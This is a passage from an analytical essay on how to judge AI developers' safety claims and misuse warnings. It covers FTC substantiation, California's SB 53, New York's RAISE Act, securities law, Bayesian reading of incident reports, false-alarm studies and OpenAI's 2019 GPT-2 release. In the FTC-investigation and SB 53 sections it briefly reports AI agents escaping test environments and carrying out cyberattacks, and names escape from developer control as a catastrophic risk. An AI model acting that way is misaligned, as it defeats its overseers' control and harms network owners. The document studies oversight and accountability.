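The developer probably didn't have a reasonable basis for calling the chatbot "safe", because five of the six factors favor more testing and 60 questions are too few. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 60 questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. At 100,000 questions a week, that would mean up to about 5,000 dangerous answers a week. A clean result on 3,000 questions would lower the limit to about 0.1%, or 100 a week.

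The developer could have made a smaller claim, for example that a pharmacist had checked 60 answers and found none dangerous. But if most readers would take this to mean that 60 answers were enough, it would have to support that as well.

*The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* argued that nobody could predict the result of weighing the factors, because a company could do it carefully and the FTC could still reach the opposite answer. It also argued that Congress probably hadn't wanted the rule. Senator Wheeler, who helped write the 1938 law the FTC was relying on, had told the Senate that the agency could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world. The first objection is weaker for safety claims, since the consequences of a false claim usually outweigh the cost of a test.

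### When an unsupported claim turns out to be true

Suppose a hospital later tests the chatbot on 20,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers. The developer's claim was probably true all along, but the developer still broke the law under the FTC's rule, just as Clifford's shipowner is still guilty even if his ship arrives safely.

The hospital's result could still help the developer in three ways. The FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, and it wrote that suing over a claim that has proved true is often inappropriate. It may also use the hospital's test to judge whether an apparent flaw in the original 60 questions mattered, though the developer can't substitute the new test for the old one. And if the FTC wins, it may impose a narrower order because of the result.

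A claim can also be false even if it was well supported when it was made. The FTC can then accuse the company of making a false claim, regardless of when the evidence that it was false appeared. The law therefore has separate charges for making a false claim and for making a claim without the evidence to support it.

### California's rule for AI developers

The FTC's rule covers every industry, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is specific to AI. It applies to frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law bans such a developer from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

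The statute's narrow definition of catastrophic risk limits the ban. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Claims that criminals will use a model to write fraudulent emails, or to break into networks while closely supervising it, fall outside the definition.

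The definition also excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so California law includes part of the marginal-risk comparison.

A false statement doesn't break the rule if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose 40 serious attempts to make a model carry out a cyberattack on its own fail, and the developer says the model can't do it. Six months later, researchers invent a new technique and the model succeeds. The exception would probably protect the developer, even though its statement was false. If the developer had stopped testing after one afternoon because it was sure of the answer, its sincerity wouldn't be enough, since the statement also has to be reasonable. If its staff had seen the model succeed twice and left this out, it would have trouble showing good faith.

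SB 53's reasonableness standard resembles a test of whether a claim was justified when it was made, but it applies only after someone has shown that the statement was false or misleading. A developer that makes a true claim on a hunch could violate the FTC's rule without violating SB 53, unless it misled people about how much it had checked. The statute doesn't list what makes a statement reasonable, so courts will have to decide.

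Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The ban covers all frontier developers, but the penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. For them, the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Whether the rule discourages warnings

SB 53 might encourage developers to stay silent, because its ban on false statements doesn't penalize a company for a warning it never gave. A company's lawyers can also easily imagine the company being sued over a warning that went too far.

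Other parts of the law limit this problem. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full versions for five years, which could help a later investigation. The law also protects employees responsible for safety from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

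The law is most likely to deter warnings that no rule requires, such as an executive's essay about what AI might do next year. The exception for reasonable statements should protect a careful essay, and the fines are small. But an executive may still choose vaguer words, because a lawyer can defend "our model could cause a catastrophe" much more easily than "we think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe". Vaguer warnings would be harder for others to check.

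### New York's version

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same rule. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and makes the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but private citizens can't sue under the act.

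According to the National Law Review, the first version of New York's law covered only falsehoods that a developer told knowingly in documents the law itself required. The final version has neither limit, so it could cover a careless false statement in an interview. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the revised law in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

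### What investors can expect

A developer that sells shares to the public must also follow securities law. This became a practical matter for AI in October 2026, when Anthropic began pitching investors on one of the largest share offerings in history (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion in an offering document isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor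 would assume. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" would normally expect the company to have asked a lawyer. The company doesn't have to disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement with six senior colleagues.

The same reasoning would apply to a developer that tells investors, "We believe our model can't carry out a cyberattack on its own." Investors would expect that somebody had tried to make the model carry one out. If nobody had, the statement could mislead them even though the company's executives believed it.

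A 1995 law gives forecasts more protection. Investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This *safe harbour* can therefore protect an honest guess that had no evidence behind it. A forecast about misuse might qualify, but a statement about what a model can do today would not. The safe harbour also doesn't cover statements made in connection with a company's initial public offering.

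Courts also refuse to infer fraud just from later bad news. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), an investor in Chase Manhattan bank complained that its reports hadn't disclosed problems with its loans. A federal appeals court found that he had mostly taken disclosures from later annual reports and argued that they belonged in earlier ones. The court rejected this as "fraud by hindsight." The judges were guarding against the same bias that Fischhoff measured in his students. An investor can still sue with stronger evidence, such as a memo showing that executives knew about the bad loans at the time.

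### How the rules treat warnings

Most of these rules developed to stop companies from overstating how good or safe their products were. They fit assurances well, but how far they apply to exaggerated warnings is largely untested.

| Rule | Assurance | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| FTC substantiation | Needs a reasonable basis before it appears in marketing. | A capability claim that helps to sell the product probably needs one too. A misuse forecast may not. |
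| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Must not be materially false or misleading if it concerns catastrophic risk, unless it was sincere and reasonable. | The same words apply, but their use against an exaggerated warning is untested. |
| Securities law | Can mislead investors by omitting how little the company checked. | Can mislead investors by understating a known problem. Liability for exaggerating a danger is much less certain. |

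If the developer that warned about its persuasive emails put the warning in a brochure for advertising agencies, "our model's emails fool people" would also be a reason to buy the model. The FTC could plausibly treat this as an objective claim about a product and ask for evidence that the developer never gathered. The prediction that criminals will commit large-scale fraud is harder to fit under the rule because it concerns what strangers will do, and few agencies would buy the model because of it. If the developer published the warning in a policy essay instead, a court might decide that it wasn't advertising, and the Constitution would then protect it more strongly.

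SB 53 does not distinguish between exaggerating a catastrophic risk and playing it down. But the legislature wrote that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks, and an attorney general might hesitate to punish a developer for exaggerating one. If a developer warns that its model gives out instructions for a weapon, and the same instructions are in a library book, the danger may not count as a catastrophic risk under the statute's definition. The state could argue that the developer misled people by presenting it as one, while the developer could answer that the ban does not cover its warning.

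Securities law gives companies reasons to warn investors, and their offering documents usually contain long lists of risks. Investors who complain about a warning usually say it was too mild. In 2021, for instance, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over reports in which it described security failures as a future risk when it had already discovered one. An investor might also claim to have overpaid for shares because a frightening warning made a model look more powerful than it was. That investor would have to show that the warning was misleading about the model's abilities, which would require the same test results that an evaluator needs.

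Because the law covers warnings unevenly, an evaluator shouldn't treat the absence of a lawsuit as a sign that a warning was justified. The six FTC factors are useful for judging a warning even where the FTC has no power to act. Two of them, the consequences of error and the cost of evidence, also help an evaluator decide when a precaution is worth taking.

### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

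The FTC is now examining AI developers under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the agency confirmed the investigation on September 30, 2026, after opening it that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

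On October 14 the FTC sent each company a document demand more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name them.

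The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. If it also obtains dated test results, it could apply its substantiation rule to particular claims. But the investigation covers much more than advertising, and the agency could instead focus on the incidents themselves or on privacy. The FTC hasn't publicly accused either company of making an unsupported claim.

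The publicity is unusual by the FTC's earlier standards. In 1984 the FTC expected that investigations into whether companies could support their claims would rarely become public before they ended, partly because outsiders had little to contribute. Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for its executives' testimony appeared to confirm this. It is hard to judge whether the scrutiny is disproportionate while the other recipients of the FTC's demands are unknown. Anthropic also said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

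On the day the FTC sent its document demands, a group of states separately sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. The states also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). If the states argue that OpenAI had too little evidence for its assurances, the dates of its safety tests will matter as much as the results.

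## What later events can show about a forecast of misuse

Later events can help show whether people misused the model as the developer predicted, but they can't settle whether the warning was justified when the developer gave it. A reported attack, or a year without one, rarely proves anything by itself, but an evaluator can work out how much either should change the odds that the prediction was right.

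### What an incident or a silence is worth

Suppose a developer forecasts that criminals will use its new model to break into company networks within six months. An evaluator thinks this forecast has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, the evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody will publicly report such a break-in and trace it to the model in that time. If it is false, there is still a 5% chance of a mistaken report, since an investigator can blame the wrong model.

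In a hypothetical set of 1,000 forecasts of this kind, about 300 are true, and 120 of those produce a public report. The other 700 are false, and 35 of those produce a mistaken report. Of the 155 reports, 120 are correct, so a report raises the probability that a forecast is true from 30% to about 77%. The other 845 forecasts produce no report, but 180 of them are true, so the absence of a report lowers the probability only to about 21%.

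The strength of each observation is measured by its *likelihood ratio*, which is its probability if the forecast is true divided by its probability if the forecast is false. For a report, the ratio is 40% divided by 5%, or 8. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 8 gives 24 to 7, which is again 77%. For silence, the ratio is 60% divided by 95%, or about 0.63, which lowers the odds only to about 1.9 to 7, or 21%.

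If monitoring were much better, so that a true forecast had a 95% chance of being followed by a public report, only 15 of the 300 true forecasts would not be followed by one. The number of false forecasts with no report would still be 665.

| Observation | Chance if the forecast is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |
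| Silence | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |
| Silence with 95% detection | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 2% |

Six months without detected misuse can leave a forecast of misuse fairly plausible or almost rule it out, depending on how good the monitoring was.

Better monitoring does less to strengthen the evidence from a report. If detection rose from 40% to 95%, a report would raise the probability to 89% instead of 77%. Checking reports more carefully would help more. If investigators cut the chance of a mistaken report from 5% to 0.5%, a report would raise the probability to 97%, even with detection still at 40%.

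Philosophers have argued over the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) reports that Elliott Sober takes it to mean that silence is typically not very *much* evidence of absence. Strevens prefers to read it as saying that silence is typically not *objective* evidence. Both readings fit the example, because the silence is weak evidence and its strength depends on the evaluator's 40% estimate. Two evaluators who disagree about the monitoring will also disagree about what the silence means, at least until somebody measures how well the monitoring works.

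If reports of misuse are more likely when a forecast of misuse is true than when it is false, a lack of reports can't make the forecast more likely. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, and that "we are just being lulled into a false sense of security". Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, answers that a secret network of saboteurs might well delay its attacks, but a lack of sabotage is still more likely if no network exists. A developer makes the same mistake as Warren if it treats a year without reported misuse as proof of how stealthy criminals have become.

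### Misuse that stays hidden

An absence of reported misuse is hard to learn from, first because misuse often goes unreported. Much of what the public knows about harm from AI comes from two databases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, scans reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database encourages users to submit reports. An attack will usually enter either database only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and makes it public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A lack of reports about a small developer's model is therefore weaker evidence that nobody misused it than a lack of reports about ChatGPT would be.

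A nearly empty incident database can be weak evidence that a harm is rare. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that in 2024 chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations with Americans who had raised the subject. After removing duplicates and general news stories, they found one individual case for that year in the OECD monitor. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the news covers deaths and lawsuits rather than bad replies, and the estimate assumes that other chatbots behave like OpenAI's. But a harm could be a thousand times rarer than this estimate, at about 2,400 cases a year, and still hardly appear in the database.

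Deliberate misuse is even harder to count, because attackers "declare nothing", as Mengesha and colleagues put it. The researchers tried to find out whether AI-assisted attacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms, and concluded that the evidence couldn't support an answer. The AI Incident Database had one matching incident for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. A yearly survey by Verizon, an American telecoms company, counted 927 and then 1,300 confirmed breaches across the financial sector, but no source recorded how many involved AI.

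The FBI had a rare chance to measure how many victims report a crime when its agents secretly gained access to the control panel of Hive, a ransomware gang, in July 2022. The access let them identify Hive's victims, as The Record's *We hacked the hackers* describes. The FBI's director estimated that only 20% of those victims had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). Former agents and officials told Axios that this was much higher than they had expected. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising* notes that companies may pay quietly to avoid bad publicity. Even victims who call the police may not tell the public, and they may not know whether the attacker used an AI model. The share of AI-assisted break-ins that become public and get traced to a particular model could therefore be far below 20%.

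Frequent misuse can come to light even if each case is unlikely to be reported. If each break-in has a 10% chance of becoming public and being traced to the model, five break-ins have a 41% chance of producing at least one report, and thirty have a 96% chance. A lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against thirty break-ins but only weak evidence against five. This calculation assumes that break-ins are discovered independently of one another. If investigators have no way to tell that an attacker used AI, thirty break-ins are no more likely than one to be traced to the model.

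An evaluator can look for hidden misuse by checking how well the developer's monitoring detects it. The developer can hire testers to pose as criminals on its own service and count how many its staff catch, although this covers only the tricks that the testers think of. Automated monitoring can't be assumed to catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were operating problems, which people have less reason to hide than misuse.

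Another test compares two lists of incidents to estimate how many are on neither. Suppose insurers know of 20 break-ins, the police know of 15, and five appear on both lists. The insurers have found a third of the break-ins known to the police. If they have also found a third of all break-ins, the total is about 60, and half of them are on neither list. The lists need to come from different sources, because two databases compiled from the same newspapers will overlap heavily and make the estimated total too small.

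Reporting laws may eventually improve detection, but mostly for regulators. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European, Californian and New York rules on AI incidents don't require the authorities to publish the reports they receive, and as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required any reports specific to AI. American rules on self-driving cars are much stricter. Companies have to report certain crashes to a federal agency, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. If those reports stopped while the cars kept driving, that would be strong evidence that such crashes had stopped.

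### Misuse that comes late

Criminals may also need longer than the forecast allows. Suppose the developer in the example gave no deadline, and only a quarter of the eventual reports would appear in the first six months. If the forecast is true, the chance of a report in that period drops from 40% to 10%. Six months without a report then lowers the probability that the forecast is true only from 30% to 29%.

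Mengesha and colleagues recount that security researchers had expected AI-assisted hacking since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but had little concrete evidence of it until early 2024. In 2025 Google's security analysts found malware with language models built into it, and by 2026 AI-assisted malware was common. A forecast made in late 2022 would therefore have looked wrong with a one-year deadline but right with a four-year one. However, the attackers of 2025 had much better models than the first ChatGPT. Their attacks support a forecast about language models in general, but are weak evidence of whether the 2022 model was dangerous.

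An evaluator can test whether the predicted misuse is merely late by looking for signs of preparation. Criminals who plan to use a model will usually try it out, discuss it with one another or build software around it. If investigators who can see criminal forums find plenty of this activity after a year, it makes sense to wait longer. If they find that criminals tried the model and gave up, delay is a poor explanation for the lack of misuse. A developer that predicted misuse by a date that has passed without it can make a new forecast with a later date, but the first forecast still failed.

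### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

If no misuse is reported, the warning may also have been a self-negating prophecy, meaning that it prevented the harm it predicted. The best-known dispute over whether a warning did this concerns the Y2K bug. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that systems would fail when they read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong.

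Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged that most of the Y2K spending had been unproductive or misdirected. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) credited the repair work of thousands of people with keeping the failures isolated and undramatic. The quiet new year can't settle this disagreement, because both views can explain it.

Comparing those who prepared with those who didn't is more informative. The CFO conceded that countries and organisations that had largely ignored the problem had little more difficulty than those that did a lot, which supports Quiggin. It replied that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. But rich countries had unprepared organisations too. In a later blog post, *Y2K*, Quiggin recalled that programmers in large organisations had fixed plenty of bugs, while small businesses and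 schools often waited to see what broke. There were also fewer faults to fix than people had feared. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) reports that fewer of the chips built into machinery were vulnerable than expected.

The repairs in large organisations probably prevented failures, since programmers found real bugs there. The experience of those who did little suggests that the wider disaster was never likely. To show how much of the money was wasted, someone would have to compare similar organisations that had similar computers but did different amounts of preparation.

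An evaluator can compare a restricted AI model with a similar unrestricted one. Suppose one developer warns that its model could be misused and offers it only to approved customers, and three months later a rival releases a model that seems equally capable to everyone. The evaluator checks that both models perform equally well on the relevant task, then looks for the same kind of misuse of each, over the same period and with the same monitoring.

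If criminals use the rival's model for break-ins, the forecast was probably right about what would have happened without the restrictions. If a year of good monitoring finds no misuse of the rival's model either, the restrictions probably weren't what prevented the harm. But the comparison can mislead. Criminals shut out of the restricted model may move to the rival's, which would then be misused more than if both had been open. And the warning may have led companies to repair their networks, which protects them from both models.

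The evaluator can check for the second problem by comparing companies that made the repairs with companies that didn't. If criminals broke into 2 of 1,000 repaired networks and 20 of 1,000 unrepaired ones, the repairs may have prevented about 18 break-ins per thousand. Companies that make repairs quickly probably have better security in general, so the evaluator should also compare the two groups' break-in rates from before the warning. If those rates already differed tenfold, the repairs may have had no effect.

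A developer can make its forecast easier to check by saying in advance what it expects to see if its precautions work. Successful restrictions should produce evidence, such as suspicious applications for access and blocked attempts at misuse. If a developer credits its precautions with preventing attacks but has no record of anyone trying, it has little support for that claim.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

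Incidents can mislead as well, because criminals might have done the same harm without the model. Suppose there were 100 break-ins a month before a model's release and 100 a month afterwards, 20 of them carried out with its help. The forecast that criminals would use the model was correct, but they seem to have swapped one tool for another. If the total had risen to 120, the model might have caused the increase, or something else might have.

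This possibility is realistic for hacking. In the breach survey that Mengesha and colleagues used, Verizon judged that AI was still mainly helping attackers automate and scale up well-known techniques. Attackers who already know a technique may not need a model to use it, though faster attacks can still mean more victims.

An evaluator can test whether the model added risk by re-creating the attack without it. A team with about the same skill as the attackers gets a copy of the victim's network and only the tools that existed before the model's release. If the team breaks in just as quickly, the incident is poor evidence that the model added any risk. If the team fails or takes ten times as long, the case for added risk is much stronger. For a series of attacks, the evaluator can compare criminals who adopted the model with similar criminals who didn't, and check whether the first group's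 attacks increased more.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that monthly media reports of AI incidents collected by the OECD monitor rose overall up to August 2026. That rise doesn't settle the question either because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, such counts combine how often people report harm, how much they use AI, and how harmful each use is. In their figures for self-driving cars, reported crashes nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Anyone who uses the 2026 attack figures to judge Anthropic's warning about Mythos has to separate the same three causes.

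### Why one result rarely settles a probability

We can learn little about a single probability forecast from its outcome, even if we know exactly what happened. People often grade forecasters with the *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

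Suppose the true chance of misuse is 30%, and one developer forecasts 30% while another forecasts 5%. If no misuse occurs, the first forecast has a squared error of 0.09 and the second 0.0025, so the second looks better even though it was worse. This will happen 70% of the time. If misuse does occur, the squared errors are 0.49 and about 0.90. Over many such forecasts, the first developer's squared error would average 0.21 and the second's about 0.27, but a single case can't show which developer forecasts better.

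If a developer issues twenty independent warnings, each giving a 10% chance of misuse, and no misuse occurs, twenty may be too few to show that the developer exaggerated. Even if all twenty probabilities were correct, the chance that none of the warnings would come true was about 12%. Thirty such warnings with no misuse would be suspicious. Twenty would be much stronger evidence of exaggeration if the developer had said 50% each time, because the chance of no misuse would then be about one in a million.

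The record is even less informative when some misuse never becomes public. If each real case has a 40% chance of becoming public, and no reports are mistaken, then each warning of a 10% risk has a 4% chance of appearing to come true. The chance that none of the twenty appears to come true rises from 12% to 44%.

The forecasts also have to be independent. If all twenty wrongly assume that criminals lack the skill to write their own attack software, they can all fail together, and the evaluator then learns about only one mistake. Warnings from several companies have the same weakness if they all rely on the same test.

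### How many famous false alarms were false

Critics of precaution often list health and environmental scares that they say came to nothing. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 of these cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), and accepted only four as false alarms. One reason the number is so low is that it is difficult to prove a warning was wrong.

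Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Most of the 88 came from four works, and many of the source works were by critics of regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk didn't exist. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where they could, then national reviews, then individual studies. Counting the cases in their list gives these totals.

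| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The largest group, with 32 cases, is the most relevant to misuse forecasts. Hansen and Tickner thought critics in these cases had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. People make the same mistake when they declare a misuse forecast wrong because little misuse was reported in a year with poor monitoring.

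But unsettled alarms can't be counted as correct either, and the review is weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. Its cases came from lists of alleged scares, not from a sample of all precautionary rules, so four in 88 isn't the rate at which precautions prove needless. Among the 32 cases with a clear verdict on the risk, 28 were real risks and four, or one in eight, were false alarms.

The definition also leaves out warnings that governments ignored. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so that warning was wrong, but Hansen and Tickner didn't count it because no government had restricted the vaccine. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of regulation but not in a study of warnings. If all 11 ignored warnings were unfounded, which is unlikely, false alarms would make up 15 of 43 cases, or about 35%.

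*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticized an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that it classified some highly uncertain risks as real risks although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he said it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. He argued that such criteria could explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they published their list and criteria so that others could try, and they stand by the main result.

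A warning can exaggerate a real risk. Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged certain sensitive forests in the eastern United States, but the American assessment that found this damage also found that most forests weren't known to be affected. Classing a risk as real therefore doesn't establish whether the original warnings described the damage accurately.

They thought some of the decisions had been reasonable even among the four false alarms. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a respiratory infection and one died. The cause was a new flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists had seen new strains appear at low levels late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next, so the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country. It stopped after vaccinating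 about 40 million people, partly because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By then there were 107 reported cases, including six deaths.

The virus didn't return anywhere in the world that winter. Vaccinating a fifth of Americans can't explain its absence everywhere else, so this warning didn't prevent the harm it predicted. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died. They are more critical of how officials made the decision. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the official committee never properly discussed the idea.

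### What would come close to settling a forecast

An observation with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the 30% forecast to about 98%, and a ratio of 1/100 would lower it to about 0.4%. Either result is close enough to conclusive for most purposes. In the running example, a report would be that strong only if the chance of a mistaken report were 0.4% or less, and silence would be that strong only if the detection rate were about 99%.

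The evidence for a forecast that a model will add to the harm from misuse would be close to conclusive if:

- the harm matched the forecast's wording and happened before its deadline;
- independent investigators traced it to the model using logs or seized computers;
- a test or comparison showed that the same people couldn't have done as much harm with other available tools.

The evidence against it would be close to conclusive if:

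- the deadline had passed, under wording that both sides accepted beforehand;
- tests of the monitoring showed that it would almost certainly have caught such misuse;
- criminals could freely use the model, or an equally capable one, throughout the period;
- repairs prompted by the warning couldn't explain why no harm occurred.

These lists apply to a forecast that the harm will happen, not to a stated probability such as 10%.

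Few cases meet either list of conditions. Warnings that a model "could" cause harm give no date by which the harm should have happened. The developer holds the logs that might connect an attack to a model, and it has no logs when criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers. OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, for instance, but the value of that finding depends on how much misuse OpenAI could have seen. A developer that believes its own warning will also usually restrict the model, which removes the best chance of proving the warning wrong. An evaluator then has to wait for a rival to release something similar, and by then defences and other tools may have changed.

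The evaluator will therefore usually get an intermediate probability, such as the 21% in the example. The evaluator should publish the assumed detection rate with it, so that anyone who later measures the actual rate can correct the probability.

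## OpenAI's GPT-2 warning of 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a fairly obscure nonprofit research lab, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word. AI researchers usually published their models in full, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it was worried about misuse. By the next day, the press was reporting that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release.

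### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI gave the warning in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a blog post whose seven authors included Jack Clark, the lab's policy director, and Dario Amodei, then also at OpenAI. They claimed that GPT-2 could write text of "unprecedented quality" that felt close to human and stayed coherent for a page or more.

The misuse forecast was much more tentative. OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" people using such models to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing. It gave no probability, deadline or estimate of the damage, and the forecast covered "systems like GPT-2", so a later model could make it true. OpenAI made only one much bolder statement about misuse, that the public "will need to become more skeptical of text they find online".

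OpenAI withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset. The company called this an experiment, admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months. OpenAI knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but thought withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications.

### How this became "too dangerous to release"

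OpenAI did not call GPT-2 too dangerous to release anywhere in the post. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed that judgement to OpenAI in both the headline and the first sentence, then quoted OpenAI's milder words further down. Two days later, TechCrunch ran the headline *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous to Release*, which left out who considered it so. When OpenAI published the full model in November, The Verge's headline, reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous* (2019), again attributed the phrase to OpenAI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one headline of this kind "overwrought".

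OpenAI bears some of the responsibility. Near the top of the post, it said it was withholding GPT-2 because of worries about malicious use, but it admitted its doubts about the decision much further down. People who hear that a lab is holding back a product for fear of misuse will naturally assume the lab thinks the product is dangerous. David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, encouraged that reading when he told Wired that someone malicious might be able to generate "high quality fake news", a remark quoted by the World Economic Forum (2019).

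OpenAI's press briefing also contributed. According to The Next Web, OpenAI emailed selected journalists in advance, and about half of the email covered GPT-2 and half the ethics of releasing language models in general. OpenAI later explained that it hadn't known this model to be dangerous but wasn't completely sure it was safe. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not". That is harsh, since the article itself called advance briefings normal practice, but OpenAI could have foreseen that journalists would combine the two subjects. Some journalists also got to try the full model, while Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained that no researchers he knew of had seen it.

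OpenAI tried to correct the impression. Clark answered critics on Twitter, and OpenAI staff joined a panel discussion that lasted more than an hour, though The Next Web doubted the general public would watch it.

### What OpenAI knew in February

OpenAI had good evidence that GPT-2 was an advance. The model set records on seven of the eight language tasks in its technical paper, without special training for any of them. One of these, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict a missing word. GPT-2 got 63% right, up from a previous best of 59%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.6. The previous record was 99, and people score about 1 or 2.

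OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses in GPT-2. The model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and it could do poorly on technical ones. It repeated itself and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand. Cockburn reported that the best-known one, about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, took ten attempts.

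A 50% success rate could still be useful to a propagandist. If each sample takes one minute to read and half are usable, finding a usable article takes two minutes on average, much less than writing one. But OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the cost of hiring writers, or with the templates that spammers already used.

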